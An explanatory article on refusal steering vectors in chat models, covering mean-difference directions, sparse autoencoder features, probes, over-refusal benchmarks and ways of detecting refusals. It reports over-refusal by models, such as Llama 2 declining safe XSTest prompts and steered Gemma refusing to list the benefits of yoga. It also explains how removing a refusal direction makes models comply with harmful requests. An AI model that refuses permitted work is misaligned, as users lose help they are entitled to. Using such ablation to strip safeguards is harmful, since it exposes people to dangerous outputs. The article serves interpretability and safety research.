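# Sources of refusal steering directions: contrastive means, sparse autoencoder features and probes

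## Refusal, activations and steering vectors

A language model refuses when it declines a request instead of answering it. Developers train chat models to refuse requests for help with violence or fraud while still answering ordinary questions. Models often get this wrong, complying with some harmful requests and refusing some harmless ones. Developers can change what a model refuses by training it further or rewriting the prompt. They can also leave the trained weights and the prompt unchanged and edit the numbers the model computes while it runs. Adding one fixed vector, called a steering vector, to those numbers can make a model refuse more or less often.

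A refusal steering vector can come from three sources. A mean difference is the average of the model's internal activations on one set of examples, such as harmful requests, minus the average on another, such as harmless ones. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network that learns to rebuild activations from a few active units out of many thousands. Each unit, or SAE feature, has a direction that can serve as the vector. A linear probe is a simple classifier that learns to tell two labelled groups of activations apart, and its weights also form a vector. Mean differences and probes need labelled examples from the start, while an SAE needs labels only afterwards, to interpret its features. For this reason, *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) treats an SAE as a set of linear probes without known labels.

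### One short request inside the model

Take the request "How can I kill a Python process?", an everyday programming question about stopping a program that has hung. The model splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector of numbers, several thousand of them in a mid-sized model. The vector then passes through a stack of layers (32 in Meta's Llama 3 8B). Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a part called an MLP, which works on one token at a time. Neither part replaces the vector; each adds something to it. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, set this out in two equations. With hᵢ for the vector of token i as it enters a layer, they amount to:

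h̃ᵢ = hᵢ + Attention(h₁, …, hᵢ)

hᵢ (next layer) = h̃ᵢ + MLP(h̃ᵢ)

This running sum is the residual stream, and its value for one token at one layer is an activation. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's activation into a probability for every possible next token, adds one token to the text and repeats. Every layer reads from the same sum and adds to it, so all later layers can read a vector inserted at layer 16.

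Each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. If a request begins "How can I kill", the activation at "kill" is the same whether the request ends harmlessly or with "a person?". An activation from the middle of a request may therefore contain very little information about whether the request is acceptable.

A chat model receives each request inside a chat template, fixed text that marks whose turn it is. In Llama 3's template, five tokens follow the request: a marker that ends the user's turn, a marker that opens a header, the word "assistant", a marker that closes the header, and a blank line. The model's reply begins right after them. Arditi and colleagues call these the post-instruction tokens. They are the same for every request, so any difference between two requests' activations at those positions must come from information the model has carried forward from the requests.

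### Concepts as directions

Steering assumes that a concept corresponds to a direction in activation space, so that moving an activation along that direction strengthens the concept. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) formalizes this as h = c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ, where each concept present contributes one vector. If this held exactly, adding more of c₁ would leave the other terms unchanged, at least at that layer.

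In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) distinguish a strong version of the hypothesis, that all features are directions, from a weak version, that some are. The strong version has known counterexamples, since some models arrange the days of the week in a circle and numbers along a spiral. The weak version is very hard to refute, but for the same reason it gives little assurance that any particular concept is a direction. The survey lists refusal among the concepts with reported linear representations, in Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 2 13B. However, the theoretical results cited in support of the hypothesis cover only a model's last layer, while steering experiments mostly use layers nearer the middle.

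A probe's accuracy also depends on how the concept is defined. Lee and colleagues describe a small model trained on the board game Othello. Linear probes reached 99% accuracy when they looked for "my" pieces versus "your" pieces, but only 62 to 75% when they looked for black versus white, which on its own might have suggested that the model does not store the board linearly. It is similarly unclear which concept a refusal direction captures. A direction that makes a model refuse might represent declining, harm, danger or something that has no name, and Arditi and colleagues say they do not know which. It seems safest to treat the idea that models store concepts linearly as a working assumption, which each experiment tests for its own model, layer and prompts.

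### Adding and removing

The basic intervention is one line:

h' = h + αv

Here h is an activation, v is the steering vector and α is the steering strength. A negative α moves the activation in the direction opposite to v. For example, if an activation had only two numbers, h = (3, 4), v = (1, 0) and α = 2 would give h' = (5, 4).

How far steering moves an activation depends on the length of v as well as the strength α, so a strength of 8 in one study can be a smaller push than a strength of 1 in another. Arditi and colleagues add the raw mean difference with α = 1, at one layer and every token position, so each activation moves by the distance between the two averages. In *Genesis Steering* (2026), Bodin, Aubinais and colleagues first scale the vector to length 1, so α is itself the distance moved. They then try every whole-number strength up to 8 on harmless prompts, adding the vector only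 at the last prompt token and at each generated token.

The second intervention takes a direction out. Write v̂ for v scaled to length 1, and v̂·h for the dot product, which measures how far h extends along v̂. Then:

h' = h − (v̂·h) v̂

In the two-number example this turns (3, 4) into (0, 4). Harmful and harmless prompts may differ along a direction that has no influence on the reply, and measuring activations would not reveal that, so the direction's effect has to be tested. Adding the direction tests whether more of it is enough to produce refusals, and removing it tests whether the model's ordinary refusals depend on it. Arditi and colleagues, using a mean difference, found that both were true in 13 open chat models. With the vector added, Gemma 7B declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. That reason fits a direction meaning "harm" or "danger"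 at least as well as one meaning "refuse".

Two further measures apply to directions before anyone steers with them. Cosine similarity compares the orientation of two vectors and ignores their lengths:

cos(u, v) = (u·v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Cosine similarity runs from 1 (same direction) through 0 (perpendicular) to −1 (opposite). In high-dimensional spaces, two random vectors are nearly always close to perpendicular. For vectors of 4,096 numbers, the typical chance value is about 1/√4096, or 0.016, so a similarity of 0.3 between two refusal directions is very unlikely to arise by chance, though it leaves most of each vector unshared. One can compare an activation with a direction in the same way. In Qwen 1.8B, Arditi and colleagues found that the last token's activation had a high cosine similarity with the refusal direction on harmful requests and a much lower one on harmless requests.

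AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well such scores separate two groups. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect separation. Because AUROC only measures detection, a direction could reach 1 and still have no effect when added to the model's activations.

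### Harmful prompts, and safe ones that sound harmful

Studies need to measure both how often a steered model refuses harmful prompts and how often it refuses requests that are safe to answer, which is called over-refusal. If they tested only harmful prompts, a vector that made the model refuse everything would get a perfect score.

The Python question comes from *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023), the best-known test of over-refusal. It has 250 safe prompts that share vocabulary with dangerous ones, 25 for each of ten types. Some use a word with two meanings or a figure of speech, and others ask about violence in a video game. The team also wrote 200 unsafe prompts by changing the safe ones as little as possible, so that "kill a Python process" becomes "kill a person". With Meta's original system prompt, Llama 2 70B fully refused 38% of the safe prompts and partly refused another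 21.6%. It fully refused 24 of the 25 prompts with a safe context, such as a game. Röttger and colleagues attribute this to oversensitivity to particular words.

XSTest no longer distinguishes well between newer commercial models. In August 2026, *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026) reported refusal rates of 0.4 to 2.8% on XSTest, while OR-Bench-Hard, a harder collection, still separated the models. This is a bigger problem for ranking models than for studying steering, because any over-refusal that a vector causes is easy to see when a model's refusal rate starts near zero.

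O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, used Microsoft's small Phi-3 Mini, which refused 90.5% of XSTest's unsafe prompts before any steering, leaving little room for a vector to show a gain. The same model refused 58.3% of the unsafe prompts in a second test set, WildGuard. Rao, Han and colleagues (2024), in *WildGuard*, built that set from 1,725 prompt-response pairs, each labeled by three annotators. Its harmful and harmless prompts both include direct requests and adversarial ones, which hide their purpose in a role-play or a hypothetical. O'Brien and colleagues report refusal rates on harmful and harmless prompts for both sets, which makes sense because WildGuard has room for improvement on harmful prompts and XSTest is a hard test on harmless ones.

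### Whether a reply counts as a refusal

All these rates depend on a person or program labelling thousands of replies. The simplest method is to search each reply for stock phrases. Arditi and colleagues count a reply as a refusal if it contains any of twelve strings, such as "I'm sorry" or "As an AI". When asked how to dispose of a dead hamster, GPT-4 said it was sorry to hear about the hamster and then helped, but the phrase matcher that Röttger and colleagues tried marked this as a refusal. The method also misses refusals that avoid the stock wording. *Refusal Steering* (2025) documents Chinese models that respond to politically sensitive questions by changing the subject, leaving out information or repeating the state's account, without an apology that a phrase matcher could detect.

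Replacing phrase matching with a harm classifier changes what is measured, from whether the model refused to whether its reply is harmful. In Rao and colleagues' example of the Python request, a correct answer is harmless, and so is a reply that declines to give instructions for violence. A harm classifier labels both "safe" and misses the over-refusal. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) reports this pattern in fine-tuned Gemma models, where the classifier Llama Guard 3 usually gave lower over-refusal rates than phrase matching. On harmful prompts, the two methods can disagree in either direction. In one example from Arditi and colleagues, a model asked for proof that the Earth is flat explained that it is round, so its reply contained neither a refusal phrase nor harmful content. In another, the reply opened with a stock refusal and then supplied the harmful material. Arditi and colleagues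 report both scores for this reason.

The remaining option is to detect refusals with a model, either a small classifier trained for the task or a large general model given written instructions. *Measuring What Matters* (2025) notes that ready-made classifiers may not fit the way a given application refuses, while large models handle context better but cost more to run. Both kinds of model did considerably better than keyword matching when Rao and colleagues compared methods by F1, which combines the share of flagged replies that are refusals with the share of refusals that are flagged. On replies to XSTest prompts, a keyword detector scored 71.0, their own WildGuard classifier 92.8 and GPT-4 98.1.

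The choice of how to detect refusals matters more under steering, since a steered model may decline in unusual words. On harmless requests, Bodin and colleagues' judge model marked 46.3% of steered replies as refusals, while a phrase pattern marked 34.4%. The two agreed on 85.2% of replies. These figures imply that roughly 13% of replies were marked as refusals only by the judge, and between 1 and 2% only by the pattern. Phrase matching would have put the over-refusal rate about a quarter lower. Bodin and colleagues also track replies that have degenerated into nonsense, which a phrase list would count as compliance.

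Even with an accurate judge, researchers must decide how to count partial refusals, in which the model objects and then answers. O'Brien and colleagues count these as full refusals on XSTest. *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026) counts each as half a refusal, using a GPT-4o judge that matched a human on 248 of 250 replies. For Llama 2's replies above, the first rule gives an over-refusal rate of 59.6% and the second gives 48.8%. Over-refusal rates from different papers are therefore only loosely comparable, and the change within one paper is usually more informative.

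Generating full replies to screen many candidate vectors is slow, so Arditi and colleagues instead measure the total probability P that the model assigns to tokens that typically begin its refusals (for Gemma, just "I"). They convert it to log-odds, log(P / (1 − P)), which is positive when a refusal opening is more likely than not. This proxy is crude for any model that also starts helpful answers with "I".

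### Damage elsewhere

A steering vector may change more than refusal, so researchers usually rerun general benchmarks with the vector in place. O'Brien and colleagues use MMLU (multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects), GSM8K (school mathematics problems) and TruthfulQA (questions that invite popular misconceptions). Without steering, Phi-3 Mini scored 68.8%, 82.5% and 65.0% on these benchmarks, respectively. TruthfulQA scores can partly depend on refusal, because the benchmark includes questions about conspiracies and stereotypes, where a model's readiness to refuse can affect its answer.

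Benchmarks register a change only when it flips an answer. KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler) is more sensitive. It compares the model's next-token probabilities without the intervention, P, and with it, Q:

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(t) log(P(t) / Q(t)), summed over all tokens t

The divergence is zero when the two distributions match and grows as they differ more. If only two tokens are possible and the untouched model gives them 90% and 10%, an intervention that shifts this to 80% and 20% produces a divergence of about 0.04, while a shift to 50% and 50% produces about 0.37. In the first case the most likely token stays the same, so a benchmark score might not change. The measure is most useful on neutral text or harmless requests, where a refusal vector ideally changes nothing. Arditi and colleagues compute it at the last token of harmless requests, with and without a candidate direction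 removed. A low value there is evidence that removing the direction has little effect on the first token of the reply, but weaker evidence about the hundreds of tokens that follow.

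## Difference of mean activations

The mean difference is the easiest of the three vectors to compute, because it needs only a forward pass on each prompt, with no training or text generation.

### The calculation

Take a set of harmful prompts and a set of harmless ones, and put each prompt into the model's chat template. Run the model on every prompt and record its activation at one layer and one token position, such as the last post-instruction token at layer 14. Then average the harmful activations, average the harmless ones, and subtract:

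r = μ₊ − μ₋

Here μ₊ is the mean harmful activation, μ₋ is the mean harmless one, and r is the steering vector. Suppose that activations had only two numbers each and that three prompts of each kind gave these values:

| | Harmful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | (4, 6) | (1, 2) |
| Prompt 2 | (6, 4) | (3, 1) |
| Prompt 3 | (5, 8) | (2, 3) |
| Mean | (5, 6) | (2, 2) |

The mean difference is (5, 6) − (2, 2) = (3, 4). Adding it to the harmless activation (3, 1) gives (6, 5), which lies among the harmful ones.

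Subtracting the averages cancels what the two sets have in common on average, such as the language or the template, and leaves every average difference in the vector, including unintended ones. Many steering studies use matched pairs, such as one question with two opposite answers, and average the difference within each pair. This gives the same vector as subtracting the two sets' averages, so the examples do not have to be paired.

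A theoretical argument also supports using averages. *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (2025) considers an idealized case in which every positive example equals its negative counterpart plus one constant vector. Every difference, and therefore their average, is then that vector. Other methods, such as principal component analysis, can miss it, because principal component analysis finds the direction along which the differences vary most, which may not be the direction they share. Real activations don't fit this case exactly, so the argument supports the mean difference only to the extent that a constant shift describes the behaviour well.

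### What the vector's length means

The length of r is the distance between the two averages, which is √(3² + 4²) = 5 in the example. If r keeps this length, a steering strength of α = 1 moves the average harmless activation onto the average harmful one. α = 1 therefore means the same thing at every layer and in every model, even where typical activations are much larger or smaller.

Like Bodin and colleagues, *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) instead scales the vector to length 1, starting from a mean difference between 450 harmful and 450 harmless prompts. In the example the rescaled vector is r̂ = (0.6, 0.8), and α = 1 now moves an activation by 1 instead of 5. To get the original push back, α has to be 5. In general:

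αr = (α‖r‖) r̂

The strength for the rescaled vector is therefore the original strength multiplied by the length of r. If a paper reports this strength without the length of r, readers cannot tell whether the steering was weak or strong compared with the gap between the mean activations for harmful and harmless prompts.

Steering adds the same vector to every activation, regardless of its starting value. In the example, adding r to the average harmful activation gives (8, 10), which is as far from the harmful average as the harmless average is, but in the opposite direction. Such activations may be rare in normal use. When Arditi and colleagues subtracted the vector instead, activations on harmless prompts moved well outside their usual range, and all 13 models became worse at predicting their own ordinary replies.

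Too much steering strength can also weaken the target trait. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, computed mean differences for 50 behaviours in Llama 3.1 8B, including personality traits and personas, and tried strengths from 1 to 20. For most behaviours, the target trait became more noticeable at low strengths, peaked, and then faded as the strength rose further. The replies became less coherent and relevant across the whole range.

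### Refusal in 13 chat models

Researchers had used mean differences for concepts such as truth and sentiment before anyone applied them successfully to refusal. In 2023 Panickssery and colleagues contrasted answers to multiple-choice questions about refusing. Their vector changed which option a model chose but did not work on full-length replies. In June 2024 Arditi and colleagues contrasted whole requests instead, and later studies of refusal directions mostly follow their method.

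"Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction" averaged activations over 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts, and set aside another 32 of each for validation. The harmful training prompts came from three public collections and included a request for phishing ideas. The harmless ones came from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions such as "Describe two benefits of going to college". No prompt appeared in more than one of the training, validation and test sets. The paper tested 13 chat models with 1.8 billion to 72 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3 families. For each model, it computed the difference between the two averages at every layer and post-instruction token, and kept the one that did best on the validation prompts. This search took about an hour for the largest models.

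They then added the chosen vector while the models answered 100 new Alpaca instructions, and the models began to refuse requests they normally comply with. The yoga refusal comes from this test. Gemma 7B also declined to list some present continuous verbs, saying that doing so would be "illegal and unethical", and declined to explain a machine learning algorithm in one sentence, saying that such algorithms could be used maliciously. The model seems to have produced a safety objection first and then fitted it to the topic.

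When the team removed the direction instead, refusal of 100 harmful requests fell sharply across the models. In a later test, reported in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026), removal ended refusal in an OLMo model and a Qwen model but only about halved it in a Llama model. This later removal was less thorough than the first team's, so the remaining refusals could come from other directions or from the part of this direction that remained.

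Adding or removing the vector does not establish what it represents. Harmfulness and refusal nearly always go together in the prompts that produced it, so subtracting the mean activations cannot separate the two. Arditi and colleagues leave the vector's meaning open, but one of their experiments favours "harm" or "danger" over "refuse". In four model pairs, they compared the refusal direction from a chat model with the activations of its base model, which had not yet been trained to follow instructions and refuse. The similarity was high on harmful prompts and low on harmless ones, much as in the chat models. A base model does not refuse harmful requests, so the direction probably represents something about the request that later training connects to refusal.

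The team also says that its extraction method is probably not the best one, since it relies on several rules of thumb. It presents the paper as proof that such a direction exists and cautions that the finding may not hold for larger or proprietary models.

### When a mean difference steers reliably

Refusal may be an unusually easy behaviour to steer. For many other behaviours, the same calculation yields a vector that works poorly. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) investigated why in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*. They used 36 sets of multiple-choice questions about an assistant's personality and attitudes, in which each question had one answer that matched a behaviour and one that did not. For each set, they computed a mean difference from 250 questions at layer 13 of Llama 2 7B Chat, added it to the model's activations on 500 other questions,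 and measured how much the model's preference shifted towards the matching answer.

Steering moved the model in the intended direction on average, but in the opposite direction on about a third of the questions. That share ranged from 3% to 50% across datasets.

Braun and colleagues found that steering worked better when the differences for individual questions agreed with one another. For each question, they took the difference between the activation with the matching answer and the activation with the other answer, then measured its cosine similarity to the average difference. One vector describes nearly all the questions well only when these similarities are high. Suppose one question gives (3, 4) and another gives (3, −4). The average is (3, 0), which has a cosine similarity of only 0.6 with each. It is also shorter, with length 3 instead of 5, because the parts that disagree cancel.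 Braun (2026), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, found this shortening in real data, where it was most pronounced for the behaviours that were hardest to steer. A short mean difference can therefore mean that the individual differences are small, or that they are large and inconsistent.

Separation between the two groups of activations also predicted success. To measure it, project every activation onto r, which gives one number per activation, and compute the discriminability index:

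d′ = |m₊ − m₋| / √((s₊² + s₋²) / 2)

Here m₊ and m₋ are the means of the projected values in the two groups, and s₊² and s₋² are the variances. In the example above, the harmful activations project to 7.2, 6.8 and 9.4, and the harmless ones to 2.2, 2.6 and 3.6. The means are 5 apart and the typical spread is about 0.9, so d′ is about 5.5. With the same means and a spread of 5, d′ would be 1 and the groups would overlap heavily. In Braun and colleagues' data, the activations for easily steered behaviours formed two tight clusters along r, while those for difficult behaviours overlapped.

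Separation, measured by d′, is the more practical check for refusal because harmful and harmless requests usually don't form natural pairs. The agreement score changes with how one pairs them, while d′ does not.

*Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, by Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), extended this work to six newer models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families and to 38 datasets, seven of them about safety. They measured separation with a signal-to-noise ratio, the squared length of r divided by the total variance of the two groups. Unlike d′, it counts variation in every direction. Its correlation with steering success ranged from 0.69 to 0.82 across models, and agreement among the differences correlated with success about as strongly. In artificial activations that they generated with a known true direction, the mean difference came closer to that direction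 as the ratio rose, with a rank correlation of 0.91. This suggests that separation matters because the mean difference is more likely to miss the true direction when activations vary a lot compared with the gap between the groups.

Bas and Novak found no such relationship across 50 behaviours, where the gap between positive and negative examples had a correlation of −0.05 with steering success. However, they did not divide the gap by the spread within each group, which could explain the disagreement. In a check on personality datasets, Bhattarai and Alhanai found that their ratio of gap to spread predicted success better than either part alone in five of six models. Bas and Novak also describe the gap once as a difference in activations and once as a difference in trait scores, so it is unclear which they measured. Their result is a good reason not to judge a vector by its length, but it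 is only weak evidence against d′.

A bigger concern is that most of this evidence comes from multiple-choice questions, where steering only has to change one token, whereas a refusal involves a whole reply. In *Sweep Less, Steer More*, Hundia, Goyal and colleagues (2026) compared multiple-choice answers with free text on three models and five behaviours, including sycophancy and hallucination but not refusal. Mean differences steered free-text replies well in most cases, and d′ still helped to identify good layers. They also tested whether steering had worked on each prompt by checking which side of the midpoint between the two averages the output's activation fell on. When the groups were well separated, this test was almost perfectly accurate on multiple-choice questions but unreliable on free text. For refusal, a high d′ probably indicates that a vector will work on average, but it is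 weak evidence about any single prompt.

### How many prompts are enough

Some early steering vectors came from a single pair of prompts. The difference between two prompts' activations reflects every way the prompts differ, including topic and wording. Averaging over more prompts reduces this noise.

A few dozen prompts are enough to give a fairly stable refusal direction. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computes a direction from about 20,000 prompts by contrasting harmful requests that the model refused with harmless ones that it answered. The researchers then recomputed it 100 times from random samples of 32 prompts of each kind. The cosine similarity with the original direction averaged 0.96 and never fell below 0.90.

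A rough formula shows what this implies for other sample sizes. If the prompts are independent draws, the similarity between a vector from n prompts per set and the true mean difference is about

cos ≈ 1 / √(1 + 1/(n × SNR))

where SNR is Bhattarai and Alhanai's signal-to-noise ratio. A similarity of 0.96 at n = 32 implies a ratio of about 0.37. With that ratio, one prompt of each kind would give a similarity of only about 0.5, while the 128 of each kind that Arditi and colleagues used would give about 0.99. If their models were similar in this respect, they had little to gain from more prompts of the same sort.

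Other behaviours can need more pairs. On the 36 multiple-choice datasets, Braun compared vectors from small random samples with a vector from 500 pairs. Most datasets passed a similarity of 0.9 at 100 pairs and 0.95 at 150. These figures are slightly too high because the samples came from the same 500 pairs. Behaviours that were easier to steer also needed fewer pairs, which is consistent with the formula if their signal-to-noise ratios are higher.

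A small sample may also limit how strongly a vector can steer. Bas and Novak found that, for a "vegan" persona, vectors from few examples worked best at low strengths, while vectors from more examples kept improving as the strength rose. Yet the gap between positive and negative examples shrank as they added data. Noise could explain both findings, because it lengthens a vector without adding to the intended effect. At a given strength, a noisy vector moves activations further in irrelevant directions.

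Adding prompts cannot correct a contrast set that captures the wrong difference. Past one or two hundred examples, how the prompts are written affects the direction far more than their number. Braun and colleagues wrote their training questions in seven formats, for instance with or without an instruction to show the behaviour. With 200 or more examples, repeated samples in one format gave almost identical vectors (similarities above 0.99). Vectors from different formats had similarities of 0.07 to 0.86, although they steered about equally well on average.

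## Which prompts to contrast

Because a mean difference keeps every average difference between the two sets, the choice of prompts determines what the vector represents. Suppose again that an activation is a sum of concept vectors. If concept j contributes the vector cⱼ wherever it occurs, and it occurs in a share pⱼ of the first set and a share qⱼ of the second, then

r = (p₁ − q₁)c₁ + (p₂ − q₂)c₂ + …

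For example, suppose every prompt in the harmful set asks for something dangerous and no prompt in the harmless set does. The model refuses 90% of the harmful set and 2% of the harmless set. A crime is mentioned in 60% of the harmful prompts and 5% of the harmless ones. The mean difference is then 1.00 × danger + 0.88 × refusal + 0.55 × crime, plus terms for tone, length and anything else that differs. Changing these weights would require different prompts.

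Researchers have used four main designs:

| Contrast | Danger of the request | Refusal | Other likely differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful and harmless prompts | Differs | Differs for most prompts | Topic, wording, tone |
| Refused and answered prompts, all harmful | Similar | Differs | Severity, how openly the request states its aim |
| The same prompt followed by a refusal or by an answer | Identical | Differs | The words of the reply |
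| Wrongly refused and answered prompts, all safe | Absent from both | Differs | Sensitive wording, type of task |

### Harmful and harmless prompts

The most common design, used by Arditi and colleagues, contrasts harmful requests with everyday instructions. It is also the least controlled, because the two sets of prompts differ in topic, vocabulary and tone as well as in harmfulness.

Such surface differences are easy to pick up. Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, trained linear probes to tell harmful instructions from harmless tasks that involve sensitive text, using only prompts that Llama 3.1 8B had refused. The probes were highly accurate from the first layer, where the model has done very little processing. The researchers suspect that the probes relied on vocabulary, since the two kinds of prompt came from different datasets. An exploratory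 post on an open model, *Harmfulness directions in OLMo 1*, similarly warns that a harmfulness direction's AUROC is often misleading unless the test prompts differ from those used to compute the direction, because superficial cues in wording and structure can raise the score.

One remedy is to spread the prompts over many topics. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* checks how varied the topics are in its own contrast sets. A language model labelled the subject of every prompt on the non-compliant side without seeing the dataset's safety categories, and the researchers merged the labels into 18 subjects. The largest, violence and weapons, covered 12% of the prompts, so no subject could have a weight above 0.12 in the equation above when the direction is computed from the whole pool. Varying the topics does not help with properties that most harmful prompts share, such as a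 furtive tone.

Matching the wording controls for more of these properties at once. Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SARSteer*, had a language model rewrite each harmful question as a safe one in similar words. For example, a question about making a fake bank statement became one about obtaining an official statement. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* uses similar "request twins", such as a plan to embezzle an employer's funds and a plan to handle them honestly. Contrasting such pairs cancels topic and much of the vocabulary, but the difference still includes both danger and refusal, because a well-trained model refuses the dangerous request in each pair and answers the other.

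### Harmfulness and refusal as separate directions

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, used the model's mistakes to distinguish harmfulness from refusal. They separately averaged activations for harmful prompts that the model refused and harmless prompts that it answered, to get the centres of two clusters. They then took harmful prompts that the model had answered and harmless prompts that it had refused, and checked which cluster each was closer to.

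At the last token of the request, the prompts that the model handled wrongly grouped by harmfulness, so a harmful prompt that it answered still lay nearer to the other harmful prompts. At the last token of the chat template, just before the reply, they grouped by the model's behaviour. A harmful prompt that it answered lay nearer to the harmless prompts it answered, and a harmless prompt that it refused lay nearer to the harmful prompts it refused.

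Zhao and colleagues computed a harmfulness direction at the last request token and found that its cosine similarity with the refusal direction was only about 0.1 in Llama 2. Adding either direction made models refuse harmless requests, so the team could not use a higher refusal rate to show that the directions had different meanings. They designed a test, which they call reply inversion, where the two directions should have opposite effects. They told the model that a user wanted to make a cake, asked whether the prompt could cause harm, and allowed only the answers "Certainly" and "No". Without steering, the model answered "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed this to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

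The cake example is ambiguous on its own, because "No" is also the unsteered answer. A second example, about a user who wants to make a bomb, is more informative because the unsteered answer was "Certainly" and adding the refusal direction changed it to "No". If the direction had made the request seem more dangerous, the answer should have stayed "Certainly".

That result does not show whether the direction represents a decision to decline or only makes words like "No" and "Sorry" more likely. When a reader asked about this, Zhao and colleagues replied that "refusal direction" is mainly a functional description, and that the direction may work by eliciting refusal tokens directly.

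In September 2026, *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* extended the comparison to GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI that writes out its reasoning before it replies. A harm direction computed from request twins at the last request token separated harmful from harmless requests very well (d′ = 5.01), but its cosine similarity with a refusal direction taken further downstream was 0.16.

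A low cosine between directions from different positions is weaker evidence of separate concepts than it seems, because the position changes too. When the same study compared harm and refusal directions at the last request token, with each coordinate rescaled to equal variance, the similarity was 0.977. The study attributes this to overlapping contrast sets. If the model refuses nearly all harmful requests and answers nearly all harmless ones, sorting prompts by harm or by refusal produces almost the same two groups. Within the model's written reasoning, the rescaled similarity was 0.49. Zhao and colleagues' analysis of mistakes is better evidence for the separation, because in those cases sorting by harm and by refusal gives different groups.

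The causal evidence is also less consistent than it first appeared. In the September study's version of reply inversion, adding the harm direction flipped 33% of replies in Qwen 2.5 14B and 23% in Llama 3.1 8B. In a stricter test that matched the lengths of the vectors and included a random direction for comparison, the harm direction flipped none of Llama's replies and pushed them slightly towards "safe".

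Separate harm and refusal directions can still be causally linked. The study measured this link by copying parts of an activation from one request to its twin and recording how far the model moved along its refusal direction. Copying only the harm component had 33% of the effect of copying the whole activation in OLMo 3 7B, 38% in Qwen 2.5 7B and 59% in Llama 3.1 8B. Harm is therefore a substantial input to refusal in these models, but much of refusal is driven by other factors. *HARC* (2026) treats the gap between the harm and refusal directions as a weakness and fine-tunes models to couple them more tightly.

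What Arditi and colleagues' vector represents is still unresolved. Their comparison with base models suggested that it represents harm. In OLMo 3, however, the base model's harmful-minus-harmless direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.155 with the chat model's refusal direction. That is about twice the level that random directions with matching statistics rarely exceed, but far too low for the two directions to be the same. The two results are not equivalent measurements, because Arditi and colleagues compared activations with a direction, whereas the OLMo study compared two directions. Both results would be compatible with a vector that mixes harm and refusal, as the equation predicts for this contrast.

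The mixture probably also depends on how varied the harmful prompts are. Zhao and colleagues found that harmfulness directions may differ between risk categories, while refusal directions are more consistent, and the OLMo 1 post also found that types of harm do not share a single direction. Averaging over many types of harm should therefore cancel part of the harm component and leave the refusal component largely intact, just as differences that point in different directions cancel in Braun and colleagues' data. A contrast set about weapons alone would keep more of the weapons-specific component.

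### Refused and answered prompts, all harmful

A more direct way to reduce the harm component is to use harmful prompts on both sides. Kwon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *ALTSTEER*, a system that steers models towards refusals with constructive alternatives, computed the refusal vector this way:

r = μ(harmful, refused) − μ(harmful, answered)

They took the activations at the final token of the chat template. Since every prompt is harmful, features of harmful content should mostly cancel.

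Other differences between the refused and answered harmful requests may not cancel fully. A model probably answers more of the harmful requests that are mild, vague or disguised, so the vector would still partly reflect how severe a request is and how openly it states its purpose.

The design also needs a model that makes enough mistakes. In the baseline test of *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, Llama 3.1 8B refused 97.4% of 313 harmful prompts. That leaves about eight prompts for the answered side, and the judges found harmful content in only about three of the replies; the rest were neither refusals nor harmful answers. With so few examples, the average would depend heavily on the topics of those prompts. This contrast is therefore hardest to use on the most cautious models. Adding disguised requests would enlarge the answered group, but the vector would then also contain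 the difference between plain and disguised wording.

Lin and colleagues tried Kwon and colleagues' design on audio-language models, which take spoken requests. The vector was meant to increase refusals, but it made four of five models more likely to comply with harmful requests. Lin and colleagues think the cause is a difference between speech and text. They compared activations for harmful and safe requests using centered kernel alignment, a similarity score from 0 to 1, and got 0.67 for text and 0.06 for speech. Refusal steering may therefore fail on speech for reasons that do not apply to text, so the result is not strong evidence against the design.

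The team also reports that a vector based on harmful and safe speech failed, but this is weak evidence about the contrast itself. They subtracted the harmful average from the safe one and added the result, which moves activations towards the safe side. Arditi and colleagues added the opposite vector to produce refusals, so their results suggest that the team's vector would reduce refusals, in speech or in text.

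### The same prompt with a refusal attached

If the same prompts appear on both sides, topic, wording and danger cancel exactly, and only what comes after the prompt can differ. Panickssery and colleagues' multiple-choice vectors, which paired each question with two answers, belong to this family. Lin and colleagues used a variant for their own steering method. They ran each spoken request once as it was and once with the text "I cannot assist with that" added, then subtracted the average activations:

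r = μ(request + refusal text) − μ(request)

Lin and colleagues compared vectors from harmful requests with vectors from safe ones, using 100 requests. In both cases, they removed the main directions along which safe requests vary, to limit over-refusal. They scored the results by the balanced refusal rate, which averages the share of harmful requests refused and the share of safe requests not refused. A model that refuses everything or nothing scores 50%.

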